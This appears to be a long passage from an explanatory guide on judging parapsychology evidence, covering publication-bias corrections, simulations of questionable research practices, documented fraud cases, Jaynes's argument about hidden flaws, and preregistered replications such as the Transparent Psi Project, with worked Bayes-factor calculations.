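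Their best-fitting line predicts the replication's effect as 0.80 times the meta-analysis's effect, minus 0.18. For a meta-analytic effect of about 0.23, the line predicts a replication effect of zero, and both 0.09 and 0.074 are well below 0.23. These results show that a literature search can easily turn up a small positive average when a large replication would find nothing. But they come from fifteen ordinary psychological effects, measured on a slightly different scale, so they can't settle whether this is true of psi.

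### What "passed four publication bias tests" means

Tressoldi and Storm write that their ganzfeld result "passes all four publication bias tests". Three of the four are the corrections in the table above. The fourth calculates how strong publication bias would have to be to reduce the effect to 0.01, which they chose as the smallest effect of interest. In the 2023 version, they said that no amount of publication bias could do this. In the 2024 version, it would happen if significant studies were four times as likely to be published as others, but their verdict stayed the same.

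Fourfold selection is not extreme, since Amorim cites an estimate from 17 meta-analyses in leading psychology journals that significant results were about 4.7 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. Psi journals have a policy of printing null results, so their selection may well be weaker. Amorim also ran the worst-case model on the 2023 data, and the non-significant studies alone showed a negligible effect in the wrong direction. Only one of Lewis and colleagues' 13 ordinary effects fell to zero under the same model.

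Tressoldi and Storm are also reassured that only 30 of the 113 studies were significant. But they estimate that a typical study had only a 9% chance of reaching significance, and at that rate about ten would have done so. Either the true effect varies widely between studies, or something favoured the significant ones. Tressoldi and Storm also cite a simulation in which questionable research practices couldn't account for the whole ganzfeld effect.

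A model can say that the paper reports four checks for missing studies and that the average effect stayed above zero in the three that re-estimated it. It should add that selective publication as strong as is common in psychology would nearly eliminate the effect. It can't say that no studies are missing or that the effect is real. The four checks don't test for sensory leakage, poor randomisation or fraud, so flawed experiments would pass all four if every one had been published.

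The Bayes factor of 89.5 needs an adjustment as well. Amorim points out that it rests on an expected effect of 0.1, apparently taken from earlier analyses of the same studies, which is a circular argument. The larger problem is that 89.5 compares psi with chance alone, when the alternative should include chance plus a file drawer. Suppose there is a probability s that selection was strong enough to make the published record as likely without psi as with it. The Bayes factor then becomes

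1 / (s + (1 − s)/89.5)

If s is 10%, this is 9, and if s is 50%, it is 2. A reader who started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would end up at 0.9% or 0.2%, compared with 8% without the adjustment.

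## Allowing for flexible analysis, error and fraud

Even if journals had published every experiment, many of the positive results could still be false. Researchers can turn chance data into a significant result, often without realising it, by choosing when to stop collecting data or which analysis to report. Psychologists call such choices questionable research practices. A receiver may also learn the target through an ordinary sense, poor shuffling may favour the pictures that receivers tend to choose, and someone occasionally cheats.

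### How ordinary choices produce false positives

Ganzfeld researchers can score the same sessions by counting only first choices as hits, giving credit for second choices, or comparing the receiver's ratings of all four pictures. If telepathy doesn't exist and a team tries five independent measures, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Hyman found this problem in the early ganzfeld studies. According to *Does Psi Exist?*, Bem and Honorton's 1994 paper, Honorton agreed and rescored 28 of the studies by first choices alone.

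Another practice is optional stopping, in which researchers check the results as they come in and stop collecting data once the results are significant. A team that checks at five evenly spaced points has about a 14% chance of a false positive, instead of 5%.

Optional stopping produces extra significant studies but doesn't change the pooled hit rate. Suppose 16 teams each run one session with a 25% chance of a hit, stop if they get one, and otherwise run a second. With average luck, four teams stop after one hit, three get a hit on the second try, and nine get none. Together they have 7 hits in 28 sessions, which is 25%. But the average of the 16 teams' own hit rates is 34%, because the four teams that stopped after one session each have a hit rate of 100%.

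### Simulating the practices in the ganzfeld data

Bierman, Spottiswoode and Bijl (2016), in *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*, asked how much of the ganzfeld effect such practices could produce. They used studies published between 1985 and 2010 because they could not simulate the weaknesses of older studies. They couldn't simulate fraud either, so they removed two high-scoring studies by a researcher whom others had linked to randomisation errors. The remaining 78 studies had 1,083 hits in 3,494 trials, a hit rate of 31%.

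Their program then generated sets of 78 simulated experiments with the same sample sizes and a true hit rate of 25%. For each experiment, it randomly chose which practices the experimenter would use if the chance arose. The table shows the effect of each practice if everyone used it whenever possible, and how often each was used in the realistic simulation that best matched the real data.

| Practice | Change in hit rate if universal (percentage points) | Rate of use in the best realistic match |
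|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a study after a poor start and calling it a pilot | +2.8 | 49% |
| Adding a promising pilot to the main study | +0.8 | 47% |
| Stopping early on a significant result | +0.9 | 32% |
| Adding sessions to a nearly significant study | −0.3 | 44% |
| Publishing selectively | +3.5 | 58% |
| Finding reasons to drop a few participants who missed | +1.2 | 41% |

To find that match, they compared the simulated and real collections on four features: the average hit rate, the gap between two ways of averaging it, the correlation between hit rate and sample size, and the spread of p-values. They measured each difference in standard deviations, squared it, and added up the four results, so a total of zero would be a perfect match. A search algorithm then adjusted the rates of use to minimize this total.

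With no limits on the rates, the total fell to 2.0, a good match. But this match required 93% of experimenters to publish selectively and 77% to drop participants who had missed. Bierman and colleagues considered this unrealistic and restricted most of the rates to ranges around those from a 2012 survey of 2,000 psychologists. The best total was then 10.15, a significant mismatch. The simulated studies reproduced the p-values and the correlation well, but their hit rate was about 2.5 points too low. The practices had therefore produced about 3.5 of the 6 points above chance, or roughly 60% of the effect.

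The p-value of 0.003 comes from the missing 2.5 points, which equal 2.96 standard deviations of the simulated hit rates. The same data are 8.2 standard deviations above what pure guessing would produce. Comparing the data with the simulation instead of pure guessing lowers the largest possible Bayes factor, exp(z²/2), from about 350 trillion to 80.

The p-value of 0.003 also assumes that the simulation included every relevant practice at a realistic rate. If one more practice added a single point, p would rise to about 0.08. Bierman and colleagues note that two or three undiscovered practices could account for the whole gap. They checked one candidate, mistakes in copying results by hand, but the fully computerised studies had slightly higher hit rates than the others.

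When they raised the true hit rate to 27%, realistic practices fitted the data well. They attribute the extra two points to either a real anomaly or an unknown practice. They estimate that a study would need about 700 participants for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, but the usual formula gives about 2,900.

### The dispute over the simulation

Lance Storm led the 2010 meta-analysis that supplied the data. In *Questions about Questionable Research Practices*, published in the Journal of Anomalous Experience and Cognition, Storm (2026) objects that the survey estimated how many psychologists had ever used a practice, not how often they used it. Bierman conceded in a 2017 email that his team had used these admission rates as rates of use, "as a lower estimate". The parapsychologist Chris Roe made the same objection in a 2021 book review, *The Mote in Thy Brother's Eye*, where he prefers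 a later survey that put the rates between less than 1% and 10%.

Bierman and colleagues had partly answered this in advance. Only about 1% of studies produce a p-value like 0.054 that a researcher could round down to 0.05, so even someone who always rounds down will do it rarely. The simulation needed the rate among studies where the practice was possible. This is a good answer for rounding but a weak one for dropping participants, which is possible in almost any study.

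Storm also found that the survey didn't ask about abandoning studies after a poor start, the practice with the second-largest effect. The figure for that practice seems to come from the question on optional stopping. He repeats another critic's complaint that the team could have asked the ganzfeld researchers what they did. Their answers might not have been reliable, but they would have been about the ganzfeld researchers themselves.

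He also argues that parapsychologists hide few failures, because their professional association has opposed selective reporting since 1975. The evidence is mixed. Bierman and colleagues cite a 1980 search that found 19 unpublished ganzfeld studies with results similar to those of 31 published ones. But they also cite a survey that found Edinburgh University's parapsychology unit had reported 70% of its significant studies and only 15% of its nonsignificant ones. The unit was therefore about 4.7 times as likely to report a significant study, and a ratio of 4 would nearly eliminate the average effect in Tressoldi and Storm's collection.

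Finally, Storm kept only the studies whose number of trials was a multiple of ten, on the theory that other totals might indicate optional stopping. The average effect barely changed, from 0.135 in 102 studies to 0.130 in 52. We can learn little from this, since a team can also stop at 30 or 40 trials, and the test doesn't address the other four practices.

If the assumed rates were too high, the practices explain less than 60% of the effect. Bancel, in *A study of heterogeneity in parapsychological databases*, used a faster simulation and concluded that the practices don't adequately explain the ganzfeld data. The unexplained part is what remains after subtracting the effect of six practices at assumed rates. It includes any effects of sensory leakage, faulty randomisation and undetected fraud, so it isn't a measurement of psi.

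### Sensory leakage and faulty randomisation

In some early ganzfeld studies, the receiver judged the same physical picture the sender had held, so fingerprints, smudges or warmth could have revealed which picture it was. Later researchers used a duplicate set of pictures. Honorton's computer-controlled experiments removed this problem, but they may have had a subtler one.

Wiseman, Smith and Kornbrot, in *Assessing Possible Sender-to-Experimenter Acoustic Leakage in the PRL Autoganzfeld*, described how sound from the sender could have reached the experimenter. The sender listened through headphones as the receiver described images, and might have cheered or stamped at a good match. The experimenter sat about 12 feet from the sender's room, with no special soundproofing, and later read the receiver's descriptions back. An experimenter who had half-heard a noise could have unintentionally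 stressed the description that prompted it. In 165 trials, the experimenter also helped the receiver compare the pictures.

During early tests, experimenters sometimes heard the sender. The laboratory then soundproofed the sender's room and added an on-screen instruction to send "silently". But nobody recorded the sounds in that room, so we can't check whether senders stayed silent.

Faulty randomisation can produce hits without any leak. Suppose a bad shuffle puts the target in first position 40% of the time and in each of the other three 20% of the time, and receivers happen to choose the positions in the same proportions. They will score 0.4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 28%, roughly the average hit rate in the largest ganzfeld collection. Hyman (1994), in *Anomaly or Artifact?*, judged Honorton's computer-controlled experiments better than earlier ones but considered their randomisation tests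 inadequate.

In *Daryl Bem and psi in the ganzfeld*, Blackmore (2017) describes her 1979 visit to Carl Sargent's laboratory in Cambridge, which had produced nine of the early ganzfeld studies. She concluded that Sargent had broken his own randomisation rules and had almost certainly cheated in one trial. Sargent denied it. Honorton had rated all nine studies as adequately randomised. When Blackmore reclassified the seven studies that had used the randomisation method she saw, poorer randomisation went with higher scores (r = −0.32). The correlation is only just significant, and only on a one-tailed test.

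Proponents reply that flaws don't explain the results. *Does Psi exist?* reports that Hyman and Honorton both found no correlation between weak protection against leakage and a study's success. Even without the two most productive laboratories, one of them Honorton's, the other 14 early studies had a combined Z of 3.67. The newer experiments, which had better controls, still had a hit rate of 32%.

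These replies rule out the idea that one careless laboratory produced the whole effect. But with 28 studies, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so a moderate effect of poor controls could easily go unnoticed. The 30 later studies that Milton and Wiseman reviewed followed the same strict guidelines and didn't confirm the effect. Flaws could also raise the average hit rate without being common or all of one kind. If one study in five had some flaw that raised its hit rate to 40%, and the rest were at chance, the average would be 28%.

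### Soal and Levy

In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a London mathematician, reported that Basil Shackleton could guess which of five animal pictures would come next. Scott (1988) recalls in *S.G. Soal* that the experiments seemed exceptionally secure. Soal brought in witnesses and had copies of the score sheets posted to a Cambridge philosopher after every session.

One participant said she had seen Soal changing 1s into 4s and 5s on a score sheet. In 1973 Christopher Scott and a colleague tested this accusation. In three of the 40 sessions, including the one she had described, they found too few target 1s where Shackleton had guessed 4 or 5, and too many hits on 4s and 5s. Such changes could account for all the success in those sessions. In 1978 Betty Markwick found that Soal had reused strings of target digits with extra digits inserted. Roe reports in *Fraud in Parapsychology and Other Sciences*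 that 75% of the inserted digits were hits, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Soal's records for a second participant, Gloria Stewart, were also unreliable. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* reports that Markwick later identified most of the surviving score sheets as rewritten copies with imitated signatures. Soal's co-worker said his own signature on one of them was forged.

In 1974 Walter Levy, the director of Rhine's institute, reported that rats could influence a random device to give themselves pleasant brain stimulation 54% of the time instead of the expected 50%. Time's *The Psychic Scandal* says that an assistant noticed him loitering near the equipment. Colleagues secretly connected a second recorder, which showed 50% while Levy tampered with the official one. He confessed and resigned at most a few months after his colleagues became suspicious.

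Roe argues that fraud is no more typical of parapsychology than of other sciences. Most of the 17 cases one critic listed were reports by outsiders that were apparently never published, and the social psychologist Diederik Stapel committed fraud in at least 55 papers. Scott answers that in parapsychology the existence of the phenomenon is in question. Roe may be right about the rate, but the sceptic's argument doesn't require parapsychologists to be unusually dishonest, because fraud at the rate found in ordinary psychology would still be far more common than a one-in-a-million event.

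### Jaynes's ceiling on belief

The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this point mathematically in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*. The Stewart records show 9,410 hits in 37,100 guesses, where chance would give about 7,420. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times as probable if she had a telepathic ability with that hit rate as they are if she was guessing, so almost any prior would seem to lead to near-certainty that she was telepathic.

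Jaynes replied that the calculation leaves out every other way to get such a report, such as recording errors, a hidden mirror, selective reporting and invented data. He called them all "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. They are all hidden flaws. If psi and a flaw predict the data equally well, the Bayes factor between them is 1, and it stays 1 however many similar experiments follow. More data can eliminate chance but can't change the odds between psi and a flaw. The probability of psi therefore has a ceiling:

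P(psi) / (P(psi) + P(flaw))

Take a prior of one in a million for psi and one in a hundred for a flaw that would explain all the data.

| Bayes factor against chance, for psi and flaw alike | Probability of psi | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no data) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 20,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10,100 | 99% |
| 10¹³⁶ | about 1 in 10,001 | 99.99% |

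The data make psi a hundred times more probable, but the reader mostly concludes that something went wrong. That conclusion was correct for Stewart's results.

The ceiling depends only on the two priors. A psi prior of one in a hundred, the top of the range defended earlier, gives a ceiling of 50% with the same probability of a flaw.

### How the argument turns into dismissal

Jaynes's argument is sound as long as psi and the flaw predict the same data. A critic can make that true by definition if they say that any result could be produced by some flaw. Each time researchers add a control, the critic supposes a new flaw that gets around it and keeps the probability of a flaw at 1%. No experiment could then raise the probability of psi above one in ten thousand, which in practice is hardly different from giving psi a prior of zero.

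A real flaw has consequences that can be tested. If warm or smudged pictures gave away the answer, they would help only receivers who saw the originals. Tampering with one recorder wouldn't change another that nobody knew about. Before Scott's analysis, another critic had proposed that Soal's assistants swapped cards, but Soal showed that this couldn't explain all the results. The accusation about altered digits succeeded because it specified which digits would be wrong. Wiseman and colleagues, who are critics themselves, complain that many others have suggested normal explanations without asking whether they were plausible.

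The penalty for vague hypotheses also applies to hypotheses about flaws. Suppose psi, based on earlier tests, predicts a hit rate between 30% and 35%, while "some flaw" allows anything from 25% to 100%. If each hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over its range, a result of 32% is 15 times as probable under psi, and the ceiling rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 670. A critic can avoid this penalty by naming a flaw that would also have produced the earlier results. The same penalty applies to proponents if they allow psi to have an effect of any size or direction.

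Jaynes knew that justified disbelief can be wrong. Educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore until a fall in France in 1803 left stones that scientists could examine. He also recalled that other researchers at first doubted one of his methods for analysing signals because the claimed improvement seemed too large. They accepted it after he and a colleague gave away the software and let doubters try it on their own data. In both cases, doubters could check the evidence without trusting the person who reported it.

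### Fixing the controls in advance

The remedy is to agree before the experiment on which controls would rule out which flaws, and then to lower the estimated probability of those flaws if the experiment uses those controls.

| Possible flaw | Control to specify beforehand | Sign that the flaw was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the target | Duplicate pictures for judging | The effect disappears with duplicates |
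| Sounds from the sender | Recorded sender's room, and an experimenter out of earshot | Hits cluster in trials with noise |
| Uneven selection of targets | Tested random generator, new order for every trial | The receivers' choices also score above chance against other trials' targets |
| Altered records | Automatic second record held by someone else | The two records disagree |
| Flexible stopping and analysis | Public registration of every session and one main test | The effect appears only in unplanned analyses |

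Suppose a sceptic starts with a probability of one in a million for psi and one in a hundred for a flaw, and agrees beforehand that the controls would catch 99% of flaws. If the experiment still succeeds, the sceptic should use one in 10,000 for a flaw, which raises the ceiling for psi to about 1%. A second success by an independent team, whose different controls would catch 99% of the remaining flaws, raises the ceiling to 50%. This assumes that the two teams don't share a weakness, such as the same faulty software. The 99% figure also needs evidence, which an auditor could get by secretly planting errors in trial runs and counting how many the controls catch.

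After a success, the sceptic can still suspect a flaw that nobody had thought of. But to raise the probability of such a flaw back to 1%, the sceptic should say specifically how it could have got past the controls and how to test for it. Proponents must accept the result too. If the second record of Levy's rats had covered 1,000 stimulations and shown exactly 500 pleasant ones, it would have favoured chance over his 54% by about 25 to 1.

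In *Options for Prospective Meta-Analysis and Introduction of Registration-Based Prospective Meta-Analysis*, Watt and Kennedy (2017) expect preregistration to remove most questionable practices but point out that software errors and fraud need separate safeguards. They also propose that analysts decide soon after a study is registered, usually before data collection begins, whether to include it in a meta-analysis, so that no one can choose studies by their results.

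A language model can easily misuse Jaynes's argument, because almost any experiment may have had a methodological flaw. If the model doubts a finding for this reason, it should name the flaw it suspects, say whether the study had a control against it, and if so, treat that flaw as less likely.

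## Weighing preregistered and jointly designed replications

As Jaynes showed, one more ordinary ganzfeld study can't help anyone choose between psi and a hidden flaw that would produce the same result, but a test with strong enough controls can. Suppose a reader has ruled out luck as the cause of a set of positive results and assigns a probability of 1% to psi and 99% to hidden flaws.

Suppose a new test controls for every flaw the reader suspects. It would succeed 95% of the time if psi is real and 5% of the time, by luck, if it isn't. A success would multiply the odds of psi by 19 and raise its probability to 16%. A failure would divide the odds by 19 and lower the probability to about 1 in 1,900. These numbers depend on how good the controls are. If one flaw in ten got past them and produced successes as reliably as psi, a success would raise the probability of psi to only 6%.

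Preregistration stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results, but proponents can still reject the outcome by saying that the conditions didn't suit psi, and sceptics by saying that information leaked to participants. Kekecs and colleagues mention an earlier preregistered replication of Bem's first experiment, run by Wagenmakers and others without Bem. The result favoured chance, and Bem later criticised the choice of pictures. A joint design deals with such objections beforehand. By approving it, proponents accept that psi should produce a positive result under these conditions, and sceptics accept that the flaws they suspect should not produce one.

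### Registered studies within parapsychology

Parapsychologists tried registration long before other psychologists did. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe a scheme that Martin Johnson and Sybo Schouten of Utrecht University started in 1976 at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. Johnson and Schouten asked researchers to submit their designs before collecting data, and accepted or rejected papers on the design alone. Caroline Watt and Jim Kennedy opened a stricter registry at Edinburgh University in 2012. They review every plan for a confirmatory study and post it on a public website, and researchers can't withdraw it once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared these registered studies with unregistered ones from the same nine journals.

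| Source | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| *European Journal of Parapsychology*, 1976 to 1992: significant hypotheses | 11 of 131 (8.4%) | 66 of 232 (28.4%) |
| Edinburgh registry, from 2012: supported hypotheses | 16 of 100 (16%) | 95 of 204 (46.6%) |
| Edinburgh registry: experiments with at least one supported hypothesis | 14 of 42 (33%) | 59 of 93 (63%) |

The 8.4% (11 of 131 hypotheses) is close to what chance would produce. If all 131 hypotheses were false, about 6.5 should still reach significance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in 15. Wiseman and Watt coded these older papers without knowing which were registered, and neither topic nor date explained the difference between the registered and unregistered papers. But the journal doesn't seem to have kept the original plans, so nobody can check whether the researchers followed them.

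Wiseman and Watt call the findings of their newer comparison "indicative rather than definitive". Nobody assigned studies to the registry at random, so registered and unregistered studies may differ in size, quality or the opportunity for fraud. Watt also runs the registry, and the two researchers coded the papers themselves, apparently not blind this time. Three of the four comparisons they cite from mainstream psychology show a similar gap. In the fourth, the registered studies were all on ordinary registries, where plans get little scrutiny, and about 68% of results were positive in both registered and unregistered studies.

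If luck produces successes 5% of the time, the excess in the newer comparison falls from about 42 percentage points to 11, so roughly three quarters of it disappears with registration. The remaining 11 points still need an explanation. If 100 independent hypotheses were all false, luck would produce 16 or more successes only about once in 27,000 times. The hypotheses weren't independent, because some experiments tested several, but counting experiments leads to the same conclusion. About five of the 42 experiments should have had at least one success by luck, and 14 did.

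Missing results can't explain all of the excess either. Of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry, researchers had discontinued five and had not yet reported results for another eight. If those 13 had tested as many hypotheses per study as the others and every one had failed, the success rate would still be about 12%. Other causes are harder to exclude. Registration doesn't prevent sensory leakage or poor randomisation. Researchers may also have departed from their plans, which Wiseman and Watt didn't check. In about a third of preregistered clinical trials, researchers depart from the plan for the main outcome. A model shouldn't attribute the 16% to chance or treat the excess as evidence for psi over a flaw in the studies.

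### The Transparent Psi Project

Kekecs and colleagues wanted a version of Bem's first experiment that both sides would accept. They contacted 142 researchers who had published on the debate or closely related topics, and 29 joined the panel, 15 of them proponents of psi and 14 opponents. Bem and Wagenmakers both took part. *The Transparent Psi Project*, the supplement to their paper, describes how the panel reached agreement. Members rated the design from 0 to 9 for quality and for protection against questionable research practices, and the team needed a median of at least 8 on both. The first version had a median of 7 for quality. After revisions, the 23 members who answered the second round gave it a median of 8 for quality and 9 for protection. The panel also approved conclusions the team had written in advance for every possible outcome.

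The safeguards went well beyond preregistration:

- The experiment ran on one central server, which sent the results to a public repository as they came in, so nobody could quietly delete a bad session.
- Experimenters had to film a practice session before they could test anyone, and the team rejected 20 of the 47 videos.
- Outside auditors examined the software, the data and the conduct of the sessions.
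- The team registered its analysis code before collecting any data.

The team could follow the results as they came in but could end the study only at five fixed points, from 37,836 erotic trials to 136,080. They would stop early only if four statistical tests agreed. One was a confidence interval for the hit rate, which had to lie wholly below 51% to favour chance or wholly above 50% to favour an effect. The others were Bayes factors with three assumptions about the size of the effect, and each had to exceed 25 to 1. In simulations, this plan led to the right conclusion more than 99% of the time when the true hit rate was 51%, and to a false claim of an effect less than once in 5,000 times under pure guessing.

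Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 participants, who chose the right curtain in 49.89% of the first 37,836 erotic trials. All four tests favoured chance, so the project stopped at the first analysis point. The team reports a Bayes factor of 72 to 1 for chance, using a prior adapted from Bem's own reply to his critics. A prior that treats every hit rate from 50% to 100% as equally likely gives about 210 to 1 for chance, because it puts more weight on larger effects.

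The result is easier to interpret when chance competes with one specific hit rate at a time:

| Hit rate if there is an effect | How strongly the data favour 50% |
|---|---|
| 53.1%, as Bem found | more than 10³³ to 1 |
| 51% | about 10,000 to 1 |
| 50.5% | about 15 to 1 |
| 50.2% | about 1.9 to 1 |

The project practically rules out an effect of the size Bem reported, but not a very small one. The agreed conclusion is that psi might be too rare or too weak for this design to detect, but that the experiment is unlikely to provide evidence for it even so.

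Kennedy, who had served on the panel, audited the project after publication. In a *Correction* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023), the team acknowledged five departures from its plan. For example, the server had overwritten its record of who had logged in, and the software auditor had ties to one of the participating laboratories. The team considers these lapses unlikely to have affected a null result but concedes that some would have cast doubt on a positive one. If the result had been positive, a sceptic who had promised to accept it would have had fair grounds to hesitate, despite all the preparation.

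The safeguards also protect better against false successes than against false failures. If psi exists, someone could have hidden it by having a program make random guesses in place of the participants. Kekecs and colleagues say this didn't happen but admit they can't easily prove it.

### Repeats of Bem's other experiments

Bem had said that his ninth experiment, on recall, should be among the easiest to repeat. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, reported three preregistered attempts, each with 50 participants and Bem's own software. In Bem's experiment, the person who corrected misspelt answers could see which words the participant would later practise. Ritchie and his colleagues gave this job to people who couldn't see them. In the replications, participants remembered slightly fewer of the words they would later practise than of the other words (p = 0.83), although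 the three studies together had a 99.9% chance of detecting an effect as large as Bem's.

Muhmenthaler, Dubravac and Meier (2022), in *The Future Failed*, repeated two priming experiments and a recall experiment with more than 2,000 people and found no evidence of precognition. As a control, they also ran each experiment in the normal order, with the cause before the response. If the familiar effect appears in the normal order, poor materials are unlikely to explain why the reversed version failed.

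### An anomaly that replicated once

The largest project of this kind produced stranger results. In a paper published in November 2025, Walleczek and colleagues moved the Transparent Psi Project's experiment online and ran three studies with 26,483 participants. The last column of the table gives the results of their software check, in which a random number generator made the guesses.

| Study | Erotic trials | Participants' hit rate | p (both directions) | Generator's hit rate |
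|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.042 | 49.98% |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.013 | 50.17% |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.496 | 49.83% |

The team designed Study 1 to look for a hit rate above 50%. The study clearly failed that test, with a Bayes factor of 159 to 1 in favor of chance. But the hit rate was low enough to make the team curious. Their plan had ruled out further analyses, but they tested for a deviation in either direction anyway, reasoning that outsiders would do the same with the public data. This gave the p-value of 0.042. They had also decided to report any such finding only alongside a new preregistered test of it.

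There were good reasons to doubt the dip. The team tested six results this way, including the dip, and luck alone makes at least one of six independent results significant about a quarter of the time. A parallel group in the same study did a version in which half the trials never showed a picture, even after a correct guess. On the trials that could show an erotic picture, this group scored 50.10%.

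For Study 2, the team preregistered the prediction that the hit rate would differ from 50% in either direction, and chose a sample large enough to detect a true rate of 49.48% more than 95% of the time. The hit rate was 49.65%, which was significant and in the same direction as before. Trials with non-erotic pictures again showed no significant effect, and neither did the generator's guesses. A model that retrieved only the first two studies would have had an unexpected result and a large preregistered test that confirmed it, a record few findings in parapsychology have.

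The Bayes factor for Study 2 is much less impressive than its p-value. Take an alternative in which psi shifts the hit rate up or down with a standard deviation of three percentage points, about the size of the shift that Bem reported. The standard error in Study 2 was 0.14 points, so the penalty for vagueness is

√(1 + 3²/0.14²) ≈ 21.5

The observed rate was 2.48 standard errors from chance, so the improvement in fit is about exp(2.48²/2), or also roughly 21.5. The two cancel, giving a Bayes factor of about 1, so someone who had expected effects of that size should not have changed their mind.

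Study 2 was stronger evidence for someone who took the 49.65% literally, since it favours that exact rate over 50% by about 22 to 1. But Study 3's hit rate of 50.07% favours chance over 49.65% by more than 1,000 to 1. If we pool all the erotic trials that participants did, including the parallel group's, the hit rate is 49.89% in 420,472 trials, and the data favour chance over the alternative with the three-point spread by about 15 to 1.

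Walleczek and colleagues call the result of Study 2 an "unidentified laboratory phenomenon". They consider a statistical fluke or an unknown fault more plausible than psi, because the result didn't replicate again and no accepted theory predicts it. They also point out that a believer could say participants in Study 2 used precognition to avoid the erotic pictures, whereas Bem's participants used it to find them. Under that interpretation, hit rates above and below 50% would both count as evidence of precognition.

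### What the proponents' replies predict

Kekecs writes that people still debate whether the Transparent Psi Project was a definitive test. Proponents of psi have several explanations for failed replications like this one. To weigh one of these explanations, an AI system should identify which results the explanation makes improbable.

One explanation is that believers in psi score above chance and disbelievers score below it, so the two effects cancel out in the average. If so, participants who do well on odd-numbered trials should also do well on even-numbered ones. Kekecs and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.026, with a confidence interval from −0.017 to 0.069. They acknowledge that 18 erotic trials per person are too few to reveal individual differences reliably, but there is no sign of the two groups.

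Bem has suggested that sceptical experimenters may be more likely to get null results. If so, participants should score higher with experimenters who believe in psi. Kekecs and colleagues measured their experimenters' belief on a scale from 0 to 36 and found no such trend. But most of the experimenters scored low on belief, and none of the reported scores was above 23. The confidence interval also allows a difference of about two percentage points between the most sceptical experimenters and the most believing ones, so the result is weak evidence against Bem's suggestion. A better test would recruit equal numbers of believers and sceptics and assign participants to them at random.

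A more radical version holds that experimenters influence the results through their own psi. The Transparent Psi Project's supplement says that nobody could control or measure this, because anyone who tried might also influence the measurement through psi. Rabeyron sees a paradox in this, since an experiment assumes that researchers affect what they observe only through known channels, and proving psi would make that assumption false. He accepts that the ganzfeld therefore can't show whether its hits come from the receiver, the experimenter or even the person who analyses the data. This is a serious concession, because it means positive results can't establish telepathy even if psi exists.

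Rabeyron also appeals to the decline effect, the supposed fading of psi in repeated experiments. He compares repeating an experiment to a comedian telling the same audience the same joke twice. Effects would also shrink if the first results owed their size to luck, flexible analysis or selective publication, so the decline alone doesn't favour psi. But when researchers preregister new experiments from the start, the first test of each new effect should succeed more often than the repeats if psi is real but fades, and no more often if it is an illusion. Someone could check this by sorting the studies in the Edinburgh registry into first tests and repeats.

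The physicist and psychologist Walter von Lucadou has a more specific theory of why psi is elusive. In his model, psi disappears whenever someone could use it to transmit information, especially in an exact repeat of an experiment. He therefore looks at many correlations at once between people and the output of a random device, and predicts how many should appear but not which ones. Experiments can count against this theory, and a 2021 paper that Lucadou coauthored reported two failed replications of the experiment.

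Other forms of elusiveness are compatible with any result, which creates a problem for the positive results too. A test either succeeds or fails, so if psi makes failure more probable, it must make success less probable. The table is based on an assumed 5% chance that a test succeeds by luck.

| How often tests succeed if psi is real | Bayes factor of a success | Bayes factor of a failure | Bayes factor of one success and nine failures |
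|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 0.21 | 1/77,000 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A proponent may choose any row but has to use the same one for successes and failures. In the bottom row, failures don't count against the claim, but successes don't support it either. A record of one success in ten tests gives a Bayes factor of at most about 1.2, whatever success rate the proponent assumes.

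Hidden flaws would produce hits in informal studies and failures in strict ones, so a proponent can't raise the odds of psi relative to a flaw by replying that psi follows the same pattern. That reply would let the early ganzfeld hits count against chance while excusing the preregistered failures. Walleczek and colleagues make the same objection to this reply, noting that known false positives also depend on flexible analysis and fail to replicate. They suggest a preregistered ganzfeld project across many laboratories, with machine-run controls like their own. It would test telepathy about as strictly as they and Kekecs tested Bem's precognition experiment.

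## Combining the evidence into one probability

The positive ganzfeld results could be due to psi, a hidden flaw or luck. Hidden flaws include selective publication, because it can also produce a positive average without psi. A model needs six inputs to compare these three explanations.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect size in the published studies | 0.074 | Measurement |
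| Effect size to expect if something raises the hit rate | 0.1, give or take 0.03 | Assumption |
| Bayes factor against luck | about 90 | Calculated from the two values above |
| How well a flaw predicts the data, compared with psi | equally well | Assumption |
| Prior probability of psi | 1 in 1,000, then 1 in a million | Assumption |
| Prior probability of a flaw | 1 in 100, then 1 in 2 | Assumption, partly open to evidence |

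Only the average effect is purely a measurement, and it describes the published studies, which may not be representative of all the studies researchers ran. The Bayes factor comes from Tressoldi and Storm's 2024 meta-analysis and depends on the effect size they chose to expect.

### The calculation

The model multiplies each prior by how well that explanation predicts the data relative to luck, then divides by the total:

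P(psi | data) = 90 × P(psi) / [90 × P(psi) + 90 × P(flaw) + P(luck)]

P(luck) is whatever probability remains after psi and the flaw.

If the prior probability of psi is a generous 1 in 1,000 and a flaw is impossible, the weight for psi is 0.001 × 90 = 0.09 and the weight for luck is 0.999. The probability of psi is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.999), or about 8%.

If a flaw has a prior of 1 in 100, its weight is 0.01 × 90 = 0.9, and the weight for luck drops to 0.989. The weights total 1.979, so the probability of psi falls to about 4.5%, with 45% for the flaw and 50% for luck. If the flaw's prior is 1 in 2, its weight is 45, and the probability of psi is about 0.2%.

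| Prior for psi | No flaw possible | Flaw prior 1 in 100 | Flaw prior 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 32% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
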